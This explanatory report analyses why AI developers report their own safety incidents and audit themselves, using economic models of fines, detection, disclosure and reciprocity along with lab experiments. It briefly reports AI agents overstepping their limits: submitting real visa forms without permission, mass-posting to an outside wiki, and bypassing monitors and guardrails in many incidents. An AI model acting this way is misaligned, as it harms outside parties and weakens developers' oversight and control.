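# What motivates AI developers to report their own safety incidents and audit themselves

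## What self-reporting and self-auditing are, and what a developer can gain or lose

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, keep records of what their systems do, and outsiders mostly cannot read these records. A developer is therefore often the first to know that one of its systems has failed, and sometimes the only one. Self-reporting means that the developer discloses such a failure to someone outside the company. Self-auditing means that it searches systematically for failures in its systems or its safety practices. Some laws now require reports, but a developer can report only what it knows, which depends a good deal on what it chooses to investigate.

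Suppose an engineer finds in test logs that a model submitted a form on an outside website without permission, and neither the site's owner nor anyone else has noticed. Something similar happened in 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that the developer Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a US government form and instead submitted the real form on a State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

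### Looking and telling

Before the engineer could find anything, the company had to decide to look, which meant keeping the logs and having someone read them. The decision to tell comes later and covers only what the company has found. Companies also differ in how thoroughly they look. According to *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of AI failures in 2026 (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitored 20 percent of the samples in the runs behind two of the cases it later reported, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents.

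Having to report incidents can also discourage developers from looking for them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts its reporting deadlines from the moment a developer becomes aware of an incident. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may therefore never face a deadline. Lawsuits create a similar incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study of insurance for AI, describes companies that call lawyers before safety engineers and conceal what an investigation found so that it can't be used as evidence of negligence. The evidence for this comes from insurance against hacking. It is plausible, but still a prediction, that AI developers will behave the same way.

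The developer in the example also can't count on being the only one to know. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. Soon afterward, in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, wrote to outside websites. A developer that keeps quiet is betting that the detection probability, the chance that an unreported incident comes to light by other means, is low.

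### Incidents, near misses and audits

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. If a model sends a form without authorization, that is an incident even if it does no damage. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when the model tries to send the form and a filter blocks it.

Other definitions differ on whether an incident must have caused harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count both events that did harm and near misses, which could have done harm, as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that most policy documents, including the EU's AI Act, focus mainly on harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public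 collection, also includes near harm. Under a harm-based definition, the unauthorized form may not be reportable. The Next Web found the same gap in the European code, which has no clear category for misalignment (behavior that departs from the goals, instructions or limits a developer set) that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm.

Whether a company records near misses matters because they are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that they occur up to 300 times as often. That figure comes from outside AI and may not carry over, but if the ratio in AI is similar, a company that records only harmful events misses most of what it could learn. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

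In a self-audit, a company deliberately searches for safety problems, for example by having an engineer go through every log of a certain kind, rather than read one log because a customer complained. The search can find incidents, as well as flaws that have not yet led to one. It can check whether staff followed the company's safety rules or whether the rules work, and a company can pass the first check while failing the second. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' published safety policies, points out that the policy of the Emirati company G42 promises internal audits to verify compliance, but that compliance does not prove the controls are effective.

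In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the developer and forms its own judgment. The reason to bring in an outsider is that the developer has a conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company eager to release a model also judges whether it is safe to release, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. Outsiders face less of that pressure but usually have much less access. One way to try to get both independence and access is an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who has access to a developer's internal systems or staff over a period. Brundage and colleagues note that the US already supervises its largest financial institutions and its nuclear plants this way.

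A developer can give an outside evaluator access to its models and still influence how much of the evidence readers see. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator METR examined developers' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR made its own judgments and wrote a private report for each company, but each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

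### Who hears of it, and who decides

A developer that intends to report a safety problem has to choose whom to tell. The affected party, a regulator, other developers and the public can each do something different with the information.

The affected party, here the owner of the website, can repair the damage and close the gap, or sue. Other developers can check whether their own models do the same thing, but Brundage, Avin and colleagues warn in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that rivals who exchange commercially sensitive plans may raise antitrust concerns. A regulator can warn others or punish the developer. Wei and Heim think a single reporting system rarely does both well, since the prospect of a fine deters reports from which others could learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters themselves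 share an interest in catching, or where reporters get something in return.

The public includes customers, journalists and investors, who cannot inspect the logs but can take their money elsewhere. That pressure can improve safety. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites evidence that US mines had fewer injuries after the law required their operators to include safety records in the reports they file for investors. The paper distinguishes two views of what a company should disclose. Under financial materiality, a company has to disclose only the risks that matter to investors, on the reasoning that harm to others eventually comes back as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Under impact materiality, it should also disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. The unauthorized form would probably stay private under financial materiality, but the website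 owner's interest might be reason enough to disclose it under impact materiality.

A developer can report an incident to a regulator without telling anyone else, so whether it has "reported" the incident depends on which audience is meant. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but have no matching duty to tell the public.

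"The developer" includes both a company and its employees, who have different reasons to fear reporting. Someone at the company has to speak up before the company can disclose anything. Wei and Heim found in their review of other industries that individuals stay silent largely because they expect someone to identify them and retaliate, and that this fear persists even where reports are anonymous. Companies worry about legal and competitive consequences. When a government requires named reports from the company, staff may also become warier of reporting internally.

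OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to the first level. It invites people to report behavior even when they are unsure it is misconduct, on the grounds that early reports keep problems small. Such a report becomes a self-report only if management decides to take it outside the company. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted on both levels in September 2026, when it disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. When a company doesn't disclose an incident, an engineer may have kept quiet, a manager may have dropped the matter, or lawyers may have stopped the disclosure. A lower fine would help only in the last case.

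### The possible gains and losses

A developer that tells may gain in several ways:

- Customers, investors and officials may trust it more for naming its own failures.
- A regulator may reduce its penalty, and some schemes promise this in advance through a safe harbor, a rule that lowers or removes penalties for those who report promptly and meet set conditions.
- Writing up a failure makes the company work out how it happened, which may prevent a worse one.
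- Officials may listen to it more closely when they write the next set of rules.
- Staff who care about safety may be more willing to stay.
- The people in charge may believe that those affected have a right to know, and act on that.

It may also lose:

- Anyone whom the incident harmed can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit.
- Officials may respond with an investigation or with stricter regulation.
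- The company's reputation may suffer while a rival that kept quiet looks safer.
- A detailed report can expose trade secrets, or a weakness that attackers could still use.
- Competitors can learn from the report for free and go after the customers it frightens.

Most of the losses fall on the company that reports, while much of the learning goes to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues concluded from this in 2020 that developers will by default publish mainly good news. They proposed ways to reduce what a company loses by sharing, such as a neutral body that collects reports and removes details that would identify the company. Other proposals would add to the gains. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, proposes liability protection for reports made in good faith and access to anonymized lessons from the rest of the industry.

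The worry about secrets is hard to assess from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic have sought some control over what outside assessors publish because they fear trade secrets will reach competitors, according to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Ukrainian news report that relays Reuters. Scientists object that the information companies treat as secret often bears on risk, though both concerns can be valid for the same document.

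An audit takes staff time and produces records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the danger that those records will come out through legal discovery, the process by which a party to a lawsuit demands the other side's internal documents. Brundage and colleagues stress that third-party audits can also protect a company, because they can catch problems before they turn into costly incidents, and a record of careful checking can help the company show in court that it took reasonable care. Whether the records help or hurt the company probably depends on whether it fixed the problems it found, since the other side can use a written warning that managers ignored.

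A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a cautious competitor without paying for the checks. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible outside audits would let buyers tell the two apart, so the cautious developer could recover some of what it spent. A self-audit helps buyers less because they have only the developer's word for it.

### Why motives are hard to observe

A company's stated reason for disclosing an incident is weak evidence of its motive by itself, because a developer that came forward on principle would explain itself in much the same words as one that came forward because a journalist was about to publish. *Profitable Panic*, a blog post from October 2026, argues that the run of incidents and official responses that autumn had identifiable beneficiaries, among them the leading developers, who were also the loudest in warning of the danger. This is a reason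 to doubt the developers' explanations, but it doesn't prove them false, since a company can benefit from a disclosure it made for other reasons. The timing of a disclosure and what the developer risks by making it are better evidence. When a developer reveals something embarrassing to a party that could sue, before anyone else knows of it, public relations is a poor explanation, though the developer may still have expected the incident to be discovered.

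The other difficulty is that unreported incidents are mostly invisible. Criminologists call unrecorded crime the dark figure, and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI, where the company that runs the system also controls the record, the labels and the timing of release. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), relaying reporting by Axios, gives a hint of how large the dark figure may be. In September 2026, when OpenAI had just disclosed its six cases, it and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, most of them unpublished and most without any known tangible harm.

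Counting the published reports does not solve this. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily anyone reports the harm. In the simplest case the three multiply:

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share reported

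If the count doubles, any one of the three terms may have doubled. Leaving aside what outsiders discover, the last term depends on the developer's two decisions, which determine the share of incidents it finds and the share of those it discloses. Suppose two developers' systems each produce 100 incidents a year. One developer finds 80 and discloses eight, while the other finds 10 and also discloses eight. Outsiders can't tell which one searches harder or which is more open about what it finds. A company that publishes no reports may be the safest, or it may search the least, and Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm.

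Brundage and colleagues call the auditor's version of this the completeness problem. An auditor can check what a company hands over, but it is much harder to confirm that nothing important is missing. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers as one partial answer. Another partial answer is a record that includes the total number of cases as well as the incidents. For example, Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Because the total includes the clean runs, a reader can calculate a rate.

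No single kind of evidence overcomes both difficulties. Economic models can work out when self-auditing or self-reporting benefits a developer, but they assume the penalties and the probability of detection, and the real values are unknown. Experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in real cases by changing one thing at a time, such as the size of a fine, but their participants are seldom AI developers. Studies of messages measure how readers respond to different wordings of a request to report or an admission of failure. Aviation, railways and hospitals have long records of actual reporting, but under conditions that AI may lack. Wei and Heim note that some of the US aviation programs run in partnership with labor unions, and that the AI industry has almost no unions. The texts of laws and schemes set out what a developer stands to gain or lose on paper. Incident counts give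 a minimum for how much goes wrong, and insiders can sometimes explain why a report never left the company. Case reports show when the developer found the incident, told the affected party and published, and whether an outsider found it first.

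## Economic theory: when it pays to report and when it pays to look

In the early 1990s economists began to model self-reporting, mostly with polluters and unsafe workplaces in mind. Their models are simple and treat a company as a single person who cares about money, but they show which quantities a developer's decision depends on and how those quantities interact. Some results are surprising. For instance, a larger fine can make a company less willing to search its own records.

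### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, started with a regulator that can't check everyone. It examines each party with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a fine s. They then gave parties a second option, which is to admit the harmful act and pay a different fine, r, after which the regulator leaves them alone. A party that cares only about its expected costs reports if

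r ≤ p × s

The right-hand side is the expected penalty for silence. If the fine for offenders who are caught is $10 million and the regulator catches one in five, a party will report itself when the fine for doing so is at most $2 million.

Such a discount doesn't make the harmful act more attractive if the regulator sets r equal to p × s, because someone deciding whether to commit the act then expects to lose the same amount whether or not they confess. The regulator saves the cost of examining everyone who reports, and people who dislike risk are better off with a certain fine than with the chance of a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell also found that the fine for silence should be as high as possible, and that the regulator has to keep examining some of those who report nothing, because otherwise p would be zero and nobody would confess if it meant paying a fine.

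For an AI developer the fine is only part of the calculation. Suppose one of its models has caused an incident that no outsider has noticed, and take some invented figures in millions of dollars. The fine is 10. If someone else exposes the incident, the developer loses another 6, mostly from customers who leave. Reporting brings bad publicity of its own, which costs 1. Then:

cost of silence = p × (10 + 6)

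cost of reporting = reduced fine + 1

At a detection probability of 0.2, silence costs 3.2 on average, so reporting pays if the reduced fine is below 2.2. At 0.05, silence costs only 0.8. Even a fine of zero is then too high, because the publicity alone costs 1. The turning point for a complete waiver is a detection probability of 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. Below that, more leniency achieves nothing, and the regulator has to make silence more dangerous by catching more offenders or by fining them more. (At 0.05, the full fine would have to exceed 14.)

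The regulator also doesn't control all of these costs. If a report gives injured people the evidence to sue, and their claims cost the developer 3, then reporting costs 4 before any fine. At a detection probability of 0.2, the developer won't report, however lenient the regulator is. A safe harbor that covers only the regulator's own penalties can therefore fail, so some proposals for AI also cover private lawsuits.

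Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts given in practice were often too small. They also argued that the right discount depends on how much the authorities already know. Sometimes investigators can see that harm has occurred and are only looking for the culprit, as when researchers find thousands of strange posts on a wiki and don't know whose model wrote them. A confession on the first day saves them the whole search and deserves a large reduction. A confession after they have traced most of the posts deserves only a small reduction, but a small one is enough to prompt it. If the detection probability has risen to 0.5, the developer in the example faces an expected cost of 8 for staying silent and will report for any fine below 7. We should therefore expect many disclosures to come shortly before an outsider would have published anyway.

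Reports also cost something to process. Self-reporting means the regulator has to do the paperwork for everyone who confesses, not only for the offenders it would have caught. If p is the probability of detection, self-reporting saves p times the cost of an examination for each offender and adds (1 − p) times the cost of handling a case. To save money overall, an examination has to cost more than four times as much as the handling when p is 0.2, and more than 19 times as much when p is 0.05. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that it may be best not to ask for reports of acts whose harm falls below some threshold. That would matter for the tens of thousands of mostly harmless cases that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating. But in this part of the theory, a report is valuable only because it replaces detective work. Other developers can also learn from a report of a near miss, which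 is a reason to set the threshold lower.

Self-reporting also allows harm to be repaired sooner. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early word of a toxic spill makes it easier to limit the damage, and Innes (1999) built a model around this point in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*. In his model, firms that stay silent pay for a clean-up only when the authorities catch them, so with a detection probability of 0.2, four out of five hidden spills would not be cleaned up. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a developer can usually patch its own model without telling anyone. Repairing damage to someone else's system, such as a website full of unauthorized posts or a government database with false applications in it, is much harder without telling the owner.

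### When looking costs less than not looking

So far we have assumed that the developer knows about its incident. In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. The state, which would never have known about the emissions otherwise, then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) used the case to explain why a firm might prefer not to know about its own violations.

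Legal scholars had already described a similar problem with employees who break the law. Arlen (1994) named it in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) analyzed it at length in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. If a company is liable for everything its employees do, monitoring them changes its expected fines in two ways. Employees who fear discovery commit fewer offenses, which lowers the expected fines. But the government also becomes more likely to learn of the remaining offenses, for instance by demanding the company's records, which raises the expected fines.

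Their example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Without monitoring, employees commit five offenses and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each, so the company expects to pay one fine, F. With monitoring, employees commit three offenses, but the government has a one-in-two chance of detecting each. The company now expects to pay 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, and a larger fine increases the difference.

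An AI developer mostly monitors models rather than people, so its main gain from investigating is the chance to fix what it finds. Pfaff and Sanchirico modeled a firm in this situation. The firm doesn't know what harm it is causing until it pays for an investigation, which leaves documents and witnesses that make the regulator more likely to discover the harm. They showed that ordinary fines then lead to too little investigation for two reasons. First, some harms cost more to fix than the damage they do, so finding them only raises the firm's chance of a fine. Second, the firm undervalues fixing the harms that are worth fixing. If it had not investigated, the regulator would probably not have caught it, so the fine it avoids by fixing the problem is smaller, on average, than the harm it prevents.

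The developer from the earlier example now suspects that its old logs contain an incident. An audit costs 0.1 and has a 0.3 probability of finding a failure, which would cost 0.5 to repair. If the developer doesn't audit, the failure is just as likely to exist, and an outsider would expose it with a probability of 0.2. The expected cost of not auditing is therefore 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96.

Suppose the regulator reduces the fine to 1 for a developer that reports and repairs. A reported failure then costs 2.5 (1 for the fine, 1 for the publicity and 0.5 for the repair). Looking has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.85, which is 0.11 less than not looking. Now suppose the regulator offers no reduction and doubles the fine, to 20, for failures the developer knew about. Reporting would cost more than 11, so the developer keeps quiet about any failure it finds and faces an expected loss of 0.2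 × (20 + 6) = 5.2. Looking then costs 0.1 + 0.3 × 5.2 = 1.66, which is 0.70 more than not looking. The table adds two cases in between.

| Rule | Cost of a failure once the developer has found it | Expected cost with an audit | Gain from auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1 for those who report and repair | 2.5 | 0.85 | +0.11 |
| No reduction, same fine whether or not it knew | 3.2 | 1.06 | −0.10 |
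| No reduction, and audit records raise the detection probability to 0.3 | 4.8 | 1.54 | −0.58 |
| No reduction, and the fine doubles for known failures | 5.2 | 1.66 | −0.70 |

Most people would think it fair to double the fine for companies that knew of a danger and hid it. The doubled fine does no harm if there is also a good discount for reporting, because a developer that finds a danger can report it and never pay the doubled amount. Without the discount, the doubled fine mainly penalizes developers for looking for dangers.

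A regulator also has to offer more leniency to get a developer to audit itself than to get it to report a failure it already knows about. In the example, a developer that knows of a failure will report and repair it for any fine below 1.7. A developer that has not yet decided whether to audit will do so only if the fine is below about 1.37, because it also has to recover the cost of the audit. If the fine were 1.5, developers would not audit but would still report failures they found by chance, and regulators receiving those reports might conclude that the scheme worked.

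The result changes if the flaw hasn't caused an incident yet. If the developer can remove the danger with a quiet repair and has nothing to report, looking costs 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.96 for not looking. The theory predicts that developers will be much more willing to test a new model before release than to search old logs for past incidents.

Arlen and Kraakman proposed that the penalty should depend on whether the company monitored properly. If the law excuses companies that did, they aren't penalized for the extra problems their monitoring detects. They saw two difficulties. A court has to know how much monitoring is enough, which is hardest when the firms in an industry share no standard method, as is fairly true of AI. A company that is fully excused also stops paying for the harm it causes, so it will do too much of the harmful activity. They therefore preferred a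 mixed rule, with a high starting penalty that is reduced, but not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. They thought even a badly specified duty to monitor would lead companies to do some monitoring, whereas they might do none under plain liability.

Pfaff and Sanchirico worried that a regulator can't see how hard a firm has looked for violations, so they searched for signs of it. One sign is how the violation was discovered. In their example, the regulator detects 30 percent of violations at firms that investigated and 15 percent at firms that didn't. A revealing internal document plays a part in 70 percent of detections at firms that investigated and 20 percent at firms that didn't. The regulator can therefore fine a firm four-thirds of the harm when its own documents helped reveal the violation and eight times the harm when they didn't. (The paper gives the first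 figure as one-third, but the calculation only works with four-thirds.) Both kinds of firm then expect to pay exactly the harm they caused, so investigating no longer makes a firm worse off. Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer whose own logs revealed an incident would pay a smaller fine than one that had kept no logs.

Another of their proposals penalizes ignorance by charging a firm extra for a harm that it would have fixed if it had known. This is the reverse of the doubled fine in the table. Both proposals are demanding for the regulator, which has to know how investigation changes the odds of detection or what each repair would have cost.

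The simplest sign that a firm has looked for violations is that it reports some, and the US Environmental Protection Agency bases its audit policy on such disclosure. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted this approach because a firm may report its lesser violations in the hope that the regulator will look less closely for serious ones. Firms that never investigated have nothing to report, so the regulator must still keep inspectors ready.

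### What outsiders can read into silence

Besides the threat of fines, a company that stays silent faces the risk that customers will assume the worst. Economists trace this argument to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom published a version of it the same year. Suppose five developers had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 serious incidents last year. Each can prove its own number at no cost, and customers know the five numbers but not which belongs to whom. If all five stay silent, customers assume an average of 4 for each, so the developers with 0 and 2 incidents do better by publishing. The average among the silent then rises to 6, and the developer with 4 publishes as well. That raises the average to 7, so the developer with 6 publishes too, and everyone can work out that the last one had 8. Economists call this unraveling,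 and if it worked in practice, no law would have to require disclosure.

It stops working when outsiders can't tell whether a company knows anything, a limit that the accounting theorist Ronald Dye analyzed in the 1980s. Suppose customers believe that each of the five developers has a 50 percent chance of having checked its records. Some silent developers are hiding bad news, but others never looked, and those are no worse than average. Customers' best estimate for a silent developer is then about 4.9 incidents. Developers with 6 or 8 incidents therefore look better if they stay silent, because customers may mistake them for companies that haven't checked. If customers are instead 90 percent sure that every developer has looked, their estimate for a silent one rises to about 6.6 incidents, and only the developer with 8 still hides its record.

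Evidence that a company searches for safety problems can therefore put pressure on it even if nobody publishes the results. Once an embedded assessor has confirmed that a developer reviews its logs, the developer can no longer explain its silence by claiming ignorance. So a developer that expects bad news has a reason to be vague about how it searches.

Unraveling also requires customers to care about the harm. They presumably do if an AI system might delete their own files. If it harms strangers, such as the owner of a website the customer has never visited, a customer may correctly infer from a developer's silence that it is withholding bad news and buy anyway.

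### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

If customers can't force disclosure, the law could require it, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that this may lead fewer firms to test their products. In their model, firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and the cost differs from firm to firm. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become only somewhat wary of silence, since a silent firm may never have tested. When disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests has to publish whatever it finds, which makes testing less valuable to it.

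Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns 12 if customers know it is safe, 2 if they know it is dangerous, and 6 if they know that nobody has tested it. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 7 on average, only 1 more than a firm that doesn't. When disclosure is voluntary, suppose customers are wary of silence, so a silent firm earns 5. A firm that tests then earns 12 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 8.5, which is 3.5 more than a firm that doesn't test. If the test costs 2, the firm will test only if it is allowed to hide the result.

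Whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better for everyone else depends on the size of two effects. Once firms have information, others are better off if they disclose it. But more firms test when they are free to keep quiet, so more good news comes out, and Polinsky and Shavell showed that this can outweigh the bad news that stays hidden. That offers little reassurance about AI, because regulators and other developers usually need the bad news most.

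Polinsky and Shavell say that requiring companies to run tests as well as disclose the results would solve the problem if regulators knew which tests to demand, but they doubt that regulators do. For example, US rules required mattress makers to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Choosing tests is harder for AI regulators, because models can fail in ways that nobody has thought to test for. A duty to disclose also has little effect unless the authorities can find out what a company knew.

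In their model, the choice between the two rules doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, even if it was careful. Customers then needn't worry about the danger because they are always compensated. This requires victims to work out what harmed them and win their cases, so it may not help much with AI incidents that only the developer can see.

A duty to disclose may discourage some tests that weren't worth their cost. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are free to hide results investigate more than is worthwhile for society, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. A later reply, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that this conclusion depends on buyers and sellers starting out equally informed. If sellers know more from the start, a duty to disclose no longer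 gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can do better. AI developers know far more about their models than their customers do, so the reply's assumption fits them better. But neither paper is about safety testing, and we can't tell from theory alone how large the effect on testing would be in AI.

### Safety information as a public good

Other companies can learn a lot from a developer's report. Economists would class it as a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Companies supply too little of such goods because each would rather use what the others provide.

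*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) points out that a developer has little reason to accept the damage to its reputation from sharing its incidents if it can't trust its competitors to share theirs. The paper calls this a classic collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if everyone shared, but none gains by going first.

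Suppose each of five developers can share one report. Sharing lowers the reporter's payoff by 1 and raises each other developer's payoff by 0.4. If all five share, each gains 1.6 from the others' reports and loses 1 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 0.6. But a developer that withholds its report while the others share gains the full 1.6. Every developer has this incentive to withhold, so none of them shares and none gains anything.

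Besides anonymous reports to a neutral body, Avin and colleagues raised the possibility of a legal requirement to share. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, instead proposed that only developers that contribute safety information should receive any. Developers would share information about risks, harms and countermeasures with one another, but would give commercially sensitive details of how they build their models only to governments. Under this rule, a developer in the example gets 0.6 if it contributes its report and nothing if it withholds it, so it contributes.

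By the same figures, reciprocity needs at least four members to be worthwhile. With only three, each member would lose 1 by reporting and get back 0.8, so nobody joins. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will face a similar difficulty at the start, because they need pooled incident data and will have to build much of the system together. As an encouraging precedent, it cites the joint laboratory that American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. But that precedent involved insurers rather than manufacturers, and insurers gain from safety data in a way that a company reporting its own failures may not.

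A developer could also join a reciprocal scheme by contributing trivial reports while keeping the serious ones to itself, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico feared polluters would. The scheme penalizes developers that don't contribute by withholding the dangers others have found, which also puts the public at risk if a reckless developer stays out.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

All of these calculations depend on the probability of detection, which nobody knows. Kaplow and Shavell list this among the reasons people stay silent even when they would gain by confessing. With a reduced fine of 1, a developer that believes its chance of exposure is 0.05 will keep quiet and expect to lose 0.8. If the true chance is 0.2, its expected loss from silence is 3.2, which is more than the cost of 2 it would bear by reporting. The regulator doesn't know the probability either, because it never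 sees the incidents it misses, so it can't work out the right discount.

The chance of exposure also differs from one incident to the next, and the developer usually has the better idea of which ones are likely to come out. If reporting costs 2 in total, the developer in the example reports an incident only if its chance of exposure is above 12.5 percent. An incident that annoyed the owner of an outside website may pass that threshold, while one confined to the company's own test environment may not. A single published discount will therefore mostly attract reports of incidents that had a fair chance of coming out anyway.

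The probability of detection also depends on how regulators are paid. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The companies see how much a regulator has invested in detection and then decide whether to take risks. If governments pay regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator that is good at detection loses its income, because the companies behave safely and there is nobody left to catch. Regulators then stop investing in detection. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found. Their model covers unsafe development and doesn't include self-reporting, but the reasoning applies to any scheme that relies on the threat of discovery.

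These models also treat each company as a single decision-maker. In practice, the manager who decides whether to investigate usually doesn't pay the fine. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers of companies with many outside shareholders personally bear much of the cost of monitoring but don't directly bear the company's liability. A manager may also expect to have retired or changed jobs before anything comes out. So a discount on the fine that makes reporting profitable for the company may not persuade the manager to report. Arlen and Kraakman nevertheless assume that most managers give considerable weight to profits. They would keep the same rules for companies and add separate incentives for individuals, such as rewards for employees who report wrongdoing.

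Employees may also tell outsiders about an incident. Suppose ten people at the developer know of it, and each has a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18 percent, well above the 6 percent at which a complete waiver of the fine starts to motivate reporting. Once an investigation involves many staff, silence is therefore riskier and reporting more attractive. But the same risk gives a company worried about leaks a reason to keep the investigation small or never start it.

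Finally, the models include only financial motives. One can add a developer's belief that victims have a right to know as an extra cost of silence, but there is no good way to estimate its size. The publicity term is just as uncertain, and it could even be a gain. If customers admired the developer for its honesty, so that reporting gained it 0.5 instead of costing it 1, it would report at a detection probability of 0.05 for any fine below 1.3. With the original publicity cost of 1, it wouldn't report at that probability even if the fine were zero.

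## Experiments on penalties, inspections and auditors

The theory predicts that people will report a failure when reporting leaves them better off than staying silent. Economists have tested this by changing one incentive at a time, with students playing for small sums and with real companies under inspection. The results mostly go in the predicted direction, but people and firms behaved less consistently than the models predict.

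### Students who could disclose their accidents

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, recreated the decision in a computer lab. Each of 180 students at the University of Massachusetts chose how likely they were to have an accident, from 5 to 95 percent. Choosing a lower risk meant earning less. An accident itself cost the student nothing, but students faced a 60 percent chance of inspection and a $2.50 fine if an accident was discovered. Keeping quiet about an accident therefore cost $1.50 on average.

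The students first played this version and then, in varying orders, six others in which they could disclose an accident and pay a smaller fine. In three of these they learned for free whether they had had an accident, and in the other three they had to pay $0.20 to find out, much as a company pays for a self-audit. The table shows the results, and its last column is the difference between the paper's estimates of accidents and of fines.

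| Cost of finding out | Fine for disclosing | Students who chose to disclose (of 180) | Expected accidents | Accidents the authority never learned of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to disclose | – | – | 92 | 37 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 25 |
| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 19 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 13 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86 | 19 |
| $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 99 | 16 |
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 119 | 9 |

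When finding out was free and the fine for disclosing was $1.50, the same as the expected cost of not disclosing, the students took about as much care as before. The number of accidents that stayed hidden fell by almost half, and the authority needed about a quarter fewer inspections. These results match Kaplow and Shavell's model.

The good result did not hold when students had to pay $0.20 to find out whether an accident had happened. The fine for disclosing had to drop to about $0.97 to make searching worthwhile. At that level roughly half the students disclosed, but the lower fine also made accidents cheaper, so students took less care and the expected number of accidents rose from 92 to 99. The charge also put some students off. With the fine at $0.97, 117 students disclosed when finding out was free and 94 when it wasn't.

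A regulator that wants AI developers to search their own logs faces the same trade-off, because leniency generous enough to make the search worthwhile also reduces what developers lose from an incident. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the students lost nothing from an accident except the fine, whereas a developer whose model deletes a customer's files may lose the customer too. In other respects, the students' choice was easier than a developer's. They could pay $0.20 for a certain answer, while a search through a developer's logs can miss things. They also knew the exact chance of an inspection, which was high.

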